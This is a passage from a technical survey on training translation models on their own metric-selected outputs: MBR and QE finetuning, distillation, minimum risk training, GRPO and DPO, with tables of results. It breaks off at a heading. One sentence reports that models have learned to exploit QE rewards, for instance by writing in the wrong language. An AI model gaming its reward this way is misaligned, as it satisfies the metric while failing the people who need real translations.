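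Comet20 was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT, so its scores may be biased towards students trained on outputs selected with BLEURT. Professional translators ranked five of the systems in the same order as Comet20, but none of the five had been finetuned on MBR outputs.

Self-training might help, whatever the quality of the outputs, by reducing exposure bias. This is the mismatch between training, when a translation model normally continues human text, and use, when it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Finkelstein and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because outputs from PaLM-2, a very different model, helped more than the student's own. The beam search result supports this doubt, because those outputs were also the student's own and training on them made the student worse.

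### English to Japanese

For Japanese, the researchers had a weaker base model, trained on 8 million sentences, and only 1,000 sentences with human translations for finetuning. They tested QE finetuning but not MBR finetuning.

The base model scored 47.04 on Comet20. Finetuning it on human translations of the 1,000 sentences raised the score to 50.96, and finetuning it on its own QE outputs for the same sentences raised the score to 51.39. Finetuning on the model's own QE outputs for 200,000 web sentences gave 53.73 when starting from the base model and 56.69 when starting from the model finetuned on human translations. Finetuning the base model on QE outputs from PaLM-2 gave 60.63, a gain of 13.59 points. Starting from the model finetuned on human translations brought no further benefit in this case.

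These results suggest that the method helps most where human translations are scarce and a much better teacher is available. QE finetuning also scored highest in a smaller German-to-English test, which used about 30,700 inputs and the model as its own teacher. It scored 55.10, compared with 54.15 for finetuning on human translations, 53.31 for MBR finetuning and 51.77 for the base model.

### How close the students came to their teachers

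The next table compares the teacher's English–German outputs with those of the students finetuned on them, using Comet20 scores on the same test set. The first three students started from the base model and trained on 30,000 inputs, while the others started from the model already finetuned on human translations and trained on 200,000 inputs.

| Teacher and decoding method | Teacher's score | Student's score |
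|---|---|---|
| Self, beam search | 57.79 | 57.08 |
| Self, QE | 59.21 | 59.63 |
| Self, MBR | 59.35 | 58.02 |
| PaLM-2, greedy | 63.23 | 61.61 |
| PaLM-2, QE | 60.86 | 62.35 |
| PaLM-2, MBR | 63.76 | 63.62 |

The best student, with 375 million parameters and one beam search per sentence, scored higher than PaLM-2 with greedy search and nearly matched PaLM-2 with full MBR decoding.

Oddly, PaLM-2's QE outputs scored below its greedy outputs but produced the better student. One possible explanation is that QE reranking sometimes picks a bad output that the metric scores too highly. If such errors follow no pattern, the student can't learn them, but it can still learn the features that most of the selected outputs share. Finkelstein and colleagues also found that the first-phase MBR and QE students were closer to each other in wording than either was to its teacher, which fits this explanation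 but doesn't establish it. Comet20 may also give too low a score to translations that MetricX scores highly.

On BLEURT, the student trained on PaLM-2's MBR outputs remained further behind the teacher, scoring 79.39 against 82.43. That comparison favors the teacher, because MBR decoding selects the teacher's outputs by their BLEURT scores.

The students also came close to matching PaLM-2 only in German. On the Japanese test set, the best student scored 60.63, while PaLM-2 scored 70.25 with greedy search, 67.52 with QE and 72.69 with MBR.

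### Candidates, inputs and decoding methods

Generating and scoring 256 candidates per input may be wasteful. Finkelstein and colleagues made QE training sets from 32, 64, 128 and 256 candidates per input. The selected outputs improved with more candidates, but the student trained with 256 was no better than the one trained with 32. Every student also scored higher than the QE outputs it had learned from. The researchers tested only QE, but if MBR finetuning behaves the same way, using 32 candidates instead of 256 would cut the metric calls per input by a factor of 64.

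Finetuning on more inputs gave better students, though the difference was small for QE. The starting model, already finetuned on human translations, had a Comet20 score of 60.95. With 30,000 Common Crawl sentences, MBR finetuning lowered the score to 60.06 and QE finetuning lowered it to 60.62. With 200,000 sentences, MBR and QE finetuning raised it to 61.49 and 61.11, respectively. The MBR run with 30,000 sentences still raised the score on BLEURT, the metric used to select its training data, from 77.49 to 78.33.

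The source of the inputs had no consistent effect. Using news articles instead of general web text raised the score for MBR from 60.06 to 60.60 but lowered it for QE from 60.62 to 59.40. Gaps of half a point elsewhere in the results may therefore be mostly noise.

The researchers also finetuned the base model on smaller sets of human translations to compare their value with that of the model's own outputs. Training on 5,000 human translations gave a score of 59.60, about the same as training on 30,000 of the model's QE-selected outputs (59.63). In this setting, one human translation was worth about six selected outputs, but the selected outputs don't require a translator.

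Other variations did not improve the score. A mixture of MBR and QE outputs scored 59.40, between the results for each type alone, and a second round of QE finetuning lowered the score. The researchers also translated German sentences into English with QE reranking and trained the student to turn these translations back into the original German. With the selected text as input, the student scored 59.12, which kept much of the benefit but was about half a point below training on selected German outputs.

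Finetuning improved the outputs found by beam and greedy search, which look for probable outputs, but a single random sample from a finetuned student still scored several points lower. The student trained on PaLM-2's MBR outputs scored 63.62 with beam search, 62.65 with greedy search and 58.92 with epsilon sampling. The QE student scored 62.35, 62.52 and 56.22. Applying MBR decoding to an MBR-finetuned student also gave a lower score than beam search.

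### Learning from several outputs per input

The recipe discards 255 of the 256 candidates, many of which may be almost as good as the winner. In the shop example, C and D were nearly as good as B, but training on B alone makes them less likely. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Data*, trained on the n candidates with the highest MBR scores instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MBR-}n} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in Y_n(x)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

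Y_n(x) is the set of the n best candidates for input x. Setting n to 1 gives the original recipe. Selecting more candidates requires no extra metric calls, because MBR scoring has already ranked them all.

Teachers and students were PaLM-2 models of different sizes, labeled from XXXS, the smallest, to L. The researchers used about 30,000 inputs for German and 1,000 for Japanese. The table gives BLEURT scores with greedy search, where a score of 1 is roughly a perfect translation.

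| Training outputs | German: XXXS student, XXS teacher | German: XXS student, XS teacher | Japanese: XXXS student, XXS teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 0.6511 | 0.7630 | 0.5158 |
| Beam search | 0.6542 | 0.7760 | 0.5083 |
| Best 1 by MBR | 0.6806 | 0.7837 | 0.5344 |
| Best 5 | 0.6919 | 0.7874 | 0.5570 |
| Best 10 | 0.6953 | 0.7877 | 0.5722 |
| Best 20 | 0.6996 | 0.7877 | 0.5733 |
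| Best 40 | 0.7023 | 0.7873 | 0.5754 |

The smallest student kept improving up to 40 outputs. The larger German student gained little beyond five, perhaps because it was already close to its teacher's score of 0.8008.

Using forty outputs per input also gives the student forty times as many training examples, which might explain the gain by itself. Wang and colleagues checked this by training students on 5 to 40 random samples from the teacher. Those students did only about as well as students trained on human translations or beam search outputs. The researchers also tried random sampling that favoured outputs with higher MBR scores. Favouring them more strongly gave a better student, so the gain also depended on which outputs were selected.

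BLEURT both selected the outputs and scored the students, so results on other metrics matter. The XXXS student was also tested on Flores, a test set drawn from Wikipedia. Finetuning on a single MBR output per input, instead of beam search outputs, raised its COMET-22 score from 0.7796 to 0.7928 but lowered its BLEU from 25.35 to 22.09. With 40 outputs per input, both scores were higher than with beam search, at 0.8178 COMET-22 and 26.85 BLEU. A single selected output may teach the student unusual wording that a wider set balances out.

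Students trained on one MBR output per input produced the most varied samples, and variety fell as the number of outputs per input (n) grew. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite and left the cause open.

The main drawback of a larger n is longer training. With 5 to 40 outputs per input, German students took between 1.2 and 7.8 times as many update steps as students trained on beam search outputs. But they needed fewer inputs. Training on 40 outputs was about three times as data-efficient as training on one MBR output, and about fifteen times as data-efficient as training on beam search outputs.

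A larger teacher did not always produce a better student. The XXXS student scored 0.7023 after training on the XXS teacher's 40 best outputs but only 0.6762 after training on the L teacher's, even though the L model was much better at translation (0.7973 against 0.7552). Researchers call this the capacity gap, where a small student may be unable to imitate a far more capable model. Training this student first with a weak teacher and then with a stronger one raised its score slightly, from 0.7134 to 0.7179. Reversing the order did not help, nor did staged training of the larger student.

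Random samples were more useful in a different setting. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, distilled NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, into students with only 65 million parameters. They worked with English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, and trained the students on several translations of each sentence. Sampled translations were worse than beam search translations. From English into Swahili, for example, one sampling method scored 51.3 on chrF++, a variant of chrF, compared with 59.2 for beam search. But the sampled translations used a greater variety of words, which led to better students. This variety also reduced the amplification of gender bias that often comes with distillation.

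Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues also included MBR with a version of chrF as the utility. Its translations scored higher than those from beam search in six of seven directions, but by at most one point on a metric closely related to the utility. They concluded that the best decoding method depends on how well the teacher translates and how much source text is available. Wang and colleagues used different languages, models and amounts of data, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

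### NewsPaLM and an LLM as its own student

The 2023 experiments tested self-training only on the small translation model. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) extended it to PaLM-2 Bison in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*. They also released the training data so that others could use it without repeating the sampling and scoring.

The data covers translation between English and German in both directions, with source text from news articles. To keep the topics varied, the researchers grouped similar texts into several thousand clusters and drew equally from each. PaLM-2 had five example translations in its prompt and no prior finetuning on translation. It generated 512 candidates for each input, twice as many as in 2023.

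In the first part of the dataset, MBR with BLEURT chose the outputs for about a million single sentences in each direction. The second part has between 770,000 and 930,000 longer passages of up to 512 tokens in each direction. BLEURT can read only 512 tokens across the candidate and reference combined, so the researchers used QE reranking with MetricX-QE for these passages. The difference in length makes it hard to compare MBR and QE fairly with this dataset.

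The researchers then finetuned PaLM-2 on its own selected outputs. The table gives COMET-22 scores for outputs generated without searching over many candidates at inference.

| PaLM-2 Bison | English–German, WMT 2023 | German–English, WMT 2023 | English–German, WMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 84.54 | 85.36 | 83.51 |
| Finetuned on MBR sentences | 85.64 | 86.26 | 84.44 |
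| Finetuned on QE passages | 84.77 | 85.81 | 82.84 |

MBR finetuning improved every score by about a point. The English-to-German gain held for short and long inputs and for every type of text in the tests, although the MBR data consisted of single sentences, mostly from news. QE finetuning helped less, and it lowered the score on the 2024 test set. No version of PaLM-2 was finetuned on its own greedy outputs, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from MBR selection rather than from finetuning on any translations.

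That comparison does exist for a smaller model with 602 million parameters. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag first trained it on the 296 million sentence pairs of the WMT 2023 training data, then finetuned it on NewsPaLM. With the same mixture of sentences and passages, the model scored 81.49 from English to German after finetuning on greedy outputs and 82.52 after finetuning on selected outputs. Finetuning on MBR sentences alone gave the highest score, 82.69.

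The order reversed when the researchers trained the small model from scratch. Training on greedy outputs gave 81.67, on the mixture of MBR and QE outputs 79.68, and on MBR sentences alone 72.05. Part of the reason is that the test set consisted of paragraphs, and a model trained only on single sentences did badly on longer inputs. The researchers also suspect that selected outputs are harder to learn because they translate more freely. In one example, the greedy translation kept the structure of the English sentence, while the MBR translation split it in two and read more like natural German, though it also contained the ungrammatical phrase "Weißes Hauses-Pressesprecherin" for "White House press secretary".

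If freer translations are harder to learn, a model should do better by starting with literal ones. A model trained from scratch on greedy outputs and then finetuned on MBR and QE outputs scored 82.78, compared with 81.48 for the reverse order. Selected outputs seem to work best for refining a model that can already translate.

Finetuning also needed much less data than training from scratch. With a random quarter of the English–German MBR sentences, the finetuned model's score fell from 82.69 to 82.11, while the score of the model trained from scratch fell from 72.05 to 59.75.

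Wu and colleagues applied MBR self-training beyond translation, to general instructions, using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained the base models to follow instructions instead of starting from the official chat versions, which might have carried biases from earlier finetuning.

### Selected outputs in current translation models

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a released family of translation models finetuned from Gemma 3, an open LLM, in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The method is QE finetuning rather than MBR finetuning. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated 128 samples for each input, and the best according to a QE metric, MetricX-24-QE, became training data.

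The team filtered the inputs to reduce the number of translations needed. They began with a million passages for each language pair and generated two translations of each, one by greedy search and one by sampling. They kept the passages where the sample's MetricX score beat the greedy translation's by the most, since these seemed likely to gain most from a wider search, and produced up to 10,000 training examples per language pair. Selecting 10,000 inputs this way and drawing 128 samples for each takes about 3.3 million translations, compared with 128 million if every passage is sampled 128 times. However, the filter may favour passages whose samples MetricX overrates, since these also look like large improvements.

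Besides the synthetic data, the training set included human translations for languages with little other data. General instruction data made up 30% of the mixture, to stop the models from losing their other abilities. After this supervised stage, the team trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using MetricX and several other scorers as rewards.

Across 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's average MetricX score improved from 4.04 to 3.09, where lower is better, and its COMET-22 score rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 3.60 and 83.5, better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma on both metrics. COMET-22 is the more reliable measure because MetricX was also used to select the training data and as a reward.

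Human evaluation gave a more mixed result. Professional translators used MQM (lower is better here) to compare the larger TranslateGemma with the original model of the same size in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma was clearly better in seven pairs, including English to Marathi, where it scored 3.1 against the original's 4.7. The two models scored almost the same in the two pairs with German as the target. From Japanese to English, TranslateGemma was worse, at 13.4 against 11.6, which the team traced to mistranslated names. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives results only for the complete training process, so it doesn't show whether the supervised stage or reinforcement learning caused the gains or this loss.

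## Training on the expected score directly

Finetuning on selected outputs uses the metric's scores to pick a winner and then discards them. An alternative is to use the score of every sample, by training the model to raise the average score of its outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

R(y) is the score of output y. The sum runs over all possible outputs, so training has to estimate it from samples.

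### Minimum risk training

Developers of statistical translation systems had used this objective since at least 2003. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it to neural models. For each source sentence x with a human translation r, they drew 100 samples from the model, removed duplicates and added the human translation to form a set S. They then minimised

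$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, u(y, r), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The samples cover only part of the model's total probability, so Q rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. An exponent α above 1 sharpens the distribution in favour of the most probable samples, and an exponent below 1 flattens it. Shen and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.005, which makes the distribution very flat. A translation a million times as probable as another gets only about 7% more weight. With α = 0.1, quality fell sharply.

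To find the gradient, first differentiate the logarithm of Q:

$$\nabla \log Q(y) = \alpha \Big( \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \sum_{y' \in S} Q(y')\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) \Big)$$

Since ∇Q = Q ∇log Q, we can multiply this by Q(y) u(y, r), add up over the set and collect the terms for each output. The direction that lowers the loss is then

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \big(u(y, r) - \bar{u}\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, u(y, r)$$

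Moving the weights along ∇log p(y) makes y more probable. A training step therefore raises the probability of each sample that scores above the weighted average ū and lowers the probability of each sample that scores below it. The update uses only the metric's value, so the metric doesn't have to be differentiable, and a word-counting metric such as BLEU works.

Suppose the metric gives the four shop sentences scores equal to their expected utilities, and α is 1. The weighted average is 0.599. A scores 0.159 below it, while B, C and D score 0.073, 0.069 and 0.061 above it. The training step therefore makes all three correct wordings more likely, whereas training the model to copy B would have made C and D less likely.

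Training raises the probability of samples that score above the set's average, so the best sample in a bad set still gains probability. Adding the human translation ensures that the set contains at least one good text.

Shen and colleagues used BLEU as the score and started from a model already trained in the ordinary way. BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets. Two people compared translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred minimum risk training for 54% of the sentences and ordinary training for 22%, and the other preferred them for 53% and 25%. The gains were much smaller from English into French (1.4 BLEU) and German (1.6).

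TER counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. Oddly, training on BLEU cut TER more than training on TER itself did. On the Chinese–English validation set, TER fell from 60.85 to 53.48 with BLEU training and to 53.83 with TER training, which also left BLEU slightly below its starting value. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because the metric is computed on single sentences in training but on a whole test set in evaluation.

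The method needed a human translation for every training sentence and was slower than ordinary training. On the same 20 GPUs, Shen and colleagues processed 13,000 batches an hour, compared with 20,000 for ordinary training. The model changes at every step, so training has to keep generating new samples, whereas a set of selected outputs can be made once and reused. Learned metrics add more computation because each score requires running another neural network. In 2023, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* returned to minimum risk training and used such metrics as the loss.

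Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, group minimum risk training with reinforcement learning and describe both as unstable and inefficient. They point to the variance of the gradient. Two sets of samples for the same sentence can move the weights in quite different directions, especially when good samples are rare.

### The metric as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. Here the language model is the policy, an output is an action, and the metric's score is the reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

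$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \big(R(y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

for any constant b. Subtracting b changes nothing on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore cancel. But it reduces the noise. If every score lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and b is zero, training pushes up whatever the model happens to sample. With b near the average, it pushes up only the better samples.

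Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the average reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, avoids the extra network by sampling a group of G outputs for the same input and comparing them with one another. The advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

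where std is the standard deviation. Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here p_old is the model that generated the group, and p_0 is the model before finetuning. The ratio ρ is the factor by which an output's probability has changed since sampling. With ε = 0.2, the first term gives no further benefit for raising a good output's probability, or lowering a bad one's, by more than 20%. The KL term penalizes moving away from p_0.

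Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard inputs on the same scale, but it can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose the rewards are the expected utilities of the shop sentences. In a group with one copy of each sentence, A has an advantage of −1.73, while B, C and D have 0.63, 0.59 and 0.51. In a group of only B, C and D, their advantages are 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Training now pushes D down almost as hard as it pushed A, although D's expected utility is only 0.012 below B's.

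*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) classes GRPO's advantage estimate as biased, in contrast to that of RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other samples and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Including an output's own reward in the mean only multiplies the expected step by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of samples, so the division is the more serious difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

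Speech recognition offers a close parallel. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) uses the negative of the word error rate as the reward: the number of substituted, missing and extra words, divided by the length of a human transcript. It also considers a reward of 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then simply the probability of the human transcript r, and its gradient is

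$$\nabla p_\theta(r \mid x) = p_\theta(r \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

If the score rewards only an exact match with the transcript, the gradient of the expected score points in the same direction as in ordinary training on the transcript, but it is tiny when the model assigns the transcript a low probability. Word error rate gives partial credit, so the model can also learn from samples that are nearly right.

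### The KL penalty and its optimum

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a new distribution q and the starting distribution p it is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If U(y) is the fixed reward of output y, the penalised objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, U(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

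We can solve this exactly. Define

$$q^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

so that U(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p and leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q = q*. The best distribution is therefore q*, which we get by multiplying each output's old probability by exp(U/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For real models, computing Z is infeasible because it is a sum over all possible texts, so training can only approach q*. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues use the same formula to reweight samples during MBR decoding, without any training. The formula is also the starting point for DPO, which trains on ranked pairs.

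The next table applies the formula to the shop example, with expected utility as U.

| β | A ("shuts") | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 28% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 37% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

With β = 0.1, the probability of A falls nearly to zero and all three correct wordings become more likely. The odds of B over A increase by a factor of exp(0.232/0.1), or about 10, while the odds of B over C increase by only 4%. This distribution achieves about 80% of the possible gain in expected utility. Lowering β further mostly moves probability between paraphrases, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to B.

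Supervised training on B alone has the same end point, because its loss is lowest when B has a probability of 1. But it treats C and D as no better than A, so they lose probability from the first step. Training on the expected score lowers their probability only in proportion to how far their scores fall short. If this training stops early or includes a KL penalty, the model still gives probability to several good ways of saying the same thing.

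GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so its β is on a different scale from the β in this formula. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) sets β to 0.01 for translation, with groups of eight samples. It estimates the penalty from each sample as k − log k − 1, where k is the output's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. This quantity is never negative, and its average over the current model's outputs is the KL divergence. Some developers set β to zero and rely on clipping and limited training to keep the model close to its starting point.

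### Three sources of reward

Neither GRPO nor the KL penalty depends on where the reward comes from. There are three main choices:

| Source | Reward for sample yᵢ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference r | u(yᵢ, r) | A human reference for every input |
| QE metric | u(yᵢ, x) | A metric that is reliable without references |
| Agreement with other samples | (1/G) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ) | A reference-based metric |

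Only the reward for agreement is an MBR objective. Minimum risk training and minimum Bayes risk decoding have confusingly similar names because both minimise a "risk", but they average over different things. Minimum risk training averages over the outputs that the model might produce and compares each with one fixed human reference. MBR decoding takes one output and averages over the references that might be right. The reward for agreement averages over both outputs and references, and the model supplies both.

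A QE reward needs only text in the source language. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) used GRPO on a single GPU to train two sizes of NLLB-200 on translation involving 13 languages. The rewards came from CometKiwi and LaBSE, which compares embeddings of the source and the translation. Gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest and where the reward distinguished best between samples. The second condition follows from the formula for the advantage, which compares each sample's score with the group average. If all the samples in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from that input.

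Ramos and colleagues found little difference between a QE reward and a reward based on human references. They trained a T5 model to translate English into German and French, using as the reward either COMET with human references or COMET-QE without them. On the German WMT test set, both rewards gave a COMET score of 86.7, and BLEU was 35.90 with references and 35.96 without. Other models have learned to exploit QE rewards, for instance by writing in the wrong language, so Liu and colleagues combined their QE reward with separate checks on the language and on word coverage.

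### Rewarding agreement between samples

*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) tests the MBR reward directly. For each input, the current model generates a group of outputs. BLEURT scores each output against the whole group, and its average score is its reward in GRPO, which is used without a KL penalty.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on sentences from the 2021 to 2023 WMT test sets and tested them on the 2024 set, from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. The table gives average COMET scores over the three languages. The score for MBR decoding is based on 32 candidates, and the other scores are based on a single output.

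| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.631 | 0.600 |
| GRPO, random reward | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| GRPO, model grades its own outputs | 0.706 | 0.721 |
| MBR decoding, no training | 0.751 | 0.670 |
| Supervised finetuning on MBR outputs | 0.766 | 0.577 |
| GRPO, agreement reward | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Dr. GRPO, agreement reward | 0.754 | 0.741 |
| GRPO, human reference as reward | 0.801 | 0.773 |

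Training on agreement clearly improved both models. Some of the improvement did not depend on the agreement reward, since GRPO with random scores also raised COMET, by 0.012 for Llama and 0.034 for Mistral. Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO with the same reward. This fits the concern about dividing by the standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO also changes how output length affects training.

Whether training on the expected score works better than copying the selected outputs depends on the model. For Mistral, supervised finetuning on MBR outputs gave a lower score than the starting model's, but for Llama it gave the best result of any method without human references. Ichihara and colleagues emphasise Mistral and conclude that copying is unreliable. But they didn't test the translation results for significance, and a gap as small as Llama's (0.766 against 0.754) could be noise.

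With Mistral, and with Llama on Japanese, a single output from the trained model scored higher than MBR decoding with the original model. Training changes what the model is likely to sample, while MBR decoding does not. The human-reference reward still did better on both models, so agreement only partly replaces a human translation.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries, MBR decoding barely changed Llama's ROUGE score (0.362 to 0.365), but training on agreement with GRPO raised it to 0.410. Mistral went from 0.231 to 0.247 with either method. The two smallest models tested, Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse. On JBBQ, a set of Japanese multiple-choice questions about social bias, training on agreement raised Mistral's accuracy by 7.6 points to 34.4% and Llama's by 6.4 points to 49.0%. MBR decoding reached 31.0% for Mistral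 and 48.0% for Llama, so the two methods differed by only five answers out of 500 for Llama.

A model can instead grade its own outputs. This takes less compute because it needs only one call to the judge per output, and the first table shows that it can work about as well. However, the results depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. With a different prompt, the average COMET score fell below 0.5, worse than with no training.

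Ichihara and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected training step points towards higher expected utility. The proof treats each output's utility as fixed, but in practice it changes because the pseudo-references come from the model being trained. In the shop example, the expected utilities of B and A start 0.23 apart. If training reaches the distribution for β = 0.1 and we recalculate them from the new probabilities, the gap grows to 0.62, although the sentences and the metric are the same. Training can therefore strengthen existing agreement, which is a danger when the majority is wrong. Majority-vote rewards for mathematics, such as the one *CoRE* (2026) describes, can have the same problem.

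### Training compared with reranking

A developer with a good metric can use it in training or at decoding time. Ramos and colleagues compared the two by using COMET as the reward for PPO and as the utility for MBR decoding with 100 candidates. COMET scored outputs against human translations in PPO, and against the sampled candidates as pseudo-references in MBR decoding. The table shows how results changed relative to the same model with neither method, on test sets from WMT and from IWSLT, a collection of translated talks.

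| Test set | BLEU: training | BLEU: MBR | COMET: training | COMET: MBR | BLEURT: training | BLEURT: MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, German | +0.45 | −1.87 | +1.2 | +2.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| WMT, French | +1.00 | −0.73 | +1.7 | +4.5 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| IWSLT, German | +1.42 | +0.58 | +0.3 | +1.9 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| IWSLT, French | +3.01 | −2.43 | +0.8 | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |

MBR decoding raised COMET, the metric both methods were optimising, more than training did, but it lowered BLEU on three of the four test sets. Ramos and colleagues read this as a sign that reranking overfits to COMET and that training generalises better. The BLEURT scores are evidence against that reading, because neither method used BLEURT, yet MBR raised it on every test set and training lowered it slightly on every one. Automatic scores alone can't settle the question. BLEURT, which like COMET learned from human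 ratings, may share some of COMET's biases, and BLEU penalises good translations that use different words from the reference.

Training on COMET-QE, which doesn't use human references, gave similar BLEU gains to training on rewards that do, so the references don't explain the gains. BLEU was a poor reward, since training on COMET led to higher BLEU scores on both WMT test sets than training on BLEU did.

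Ramos and colleagues hoped that removing bad sentence pairs would make training more stable. For WMT German, they used COMET-QE to keep the best 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs. Training on the COMET reward added 1.2 COMET points with or without this filter, but the BLEU gain was 0.45 with the filter and 0.01 without it.

The two methods can also work together. MBR decoding with the PPO-trained model gave a higher BLEU score than MBR decoding with the original model on all four test sets, but a lower COMET score on three of them.

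Training takes time up front, but the trained model then generates text faster than MBR decoding does. For WMT German, PPO took 288 minutes, and the trained model translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes, compared with 212 minutes for MBR decoding. At those speeds, training saves time overall once there are more than about 4,200 sentences to translate. Ichihara and colleagues put the break-even point for their summarisation model at roughly 1,300 articles.

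## Preference training on ranked outputs

In preference training, the developer samples and scores the candidates once, as in supervised finetuning, whereas reinforcement learning needs new samples and scores throughout training. Supervised finetuning copies only the selected output and discards the rest of the ranking, but preference training also keeps some of the low-scoring candidates. The model learns from pairs of outputs by making the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

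The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler way to learn from human preferences. Ordinarily, people read two answers and pick the one they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces these choices with MBR scores, so the candidate with the higher expected utility becomes the preferred output of the pair.

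### The DPO loss

DPO starts from q*, the best distribution under a KL penalty. With p₀ as the starting model, rearranging the formula for q* gives the reward of an output as

$$U(y) = \beta \log \frac{q^{*}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

The constant Z, which is infeasible to compute, is the same for every output to a given input, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of a rejected output y_l from the reward of a preferred output y_w. DPO then puts the model being trained, p_θ, in the place of q*. The difference in rewards becomes a quantity that a program can compute, the margin:

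$$M = \beta \left( \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The last step is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out together with the reward formula. In this model, the probability that y_w beats y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

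$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(M), \qquad \sigma(M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

Each ratio p_θ/p₀ is the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. The margin is positive if training has raised the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the loss falls as the margin grows. The larger β is, the less the probabilities must change to produce a given margin, so a model trained with a large β tends to stay close to its starting point. With a small β it can drift far, and Yang and colleagues saw repetitive outputs at the lowest values they tried.

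A training step moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \sigma(-M)\, \big( \nabla \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big)$$

The first gradient is the same as in supervised finetuning on the preferred output. The second lowers the probability of the rejected output. The factor σ(−M) is one half at the start of training and shrinks as the margin M grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect.

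### One pair from the shop example

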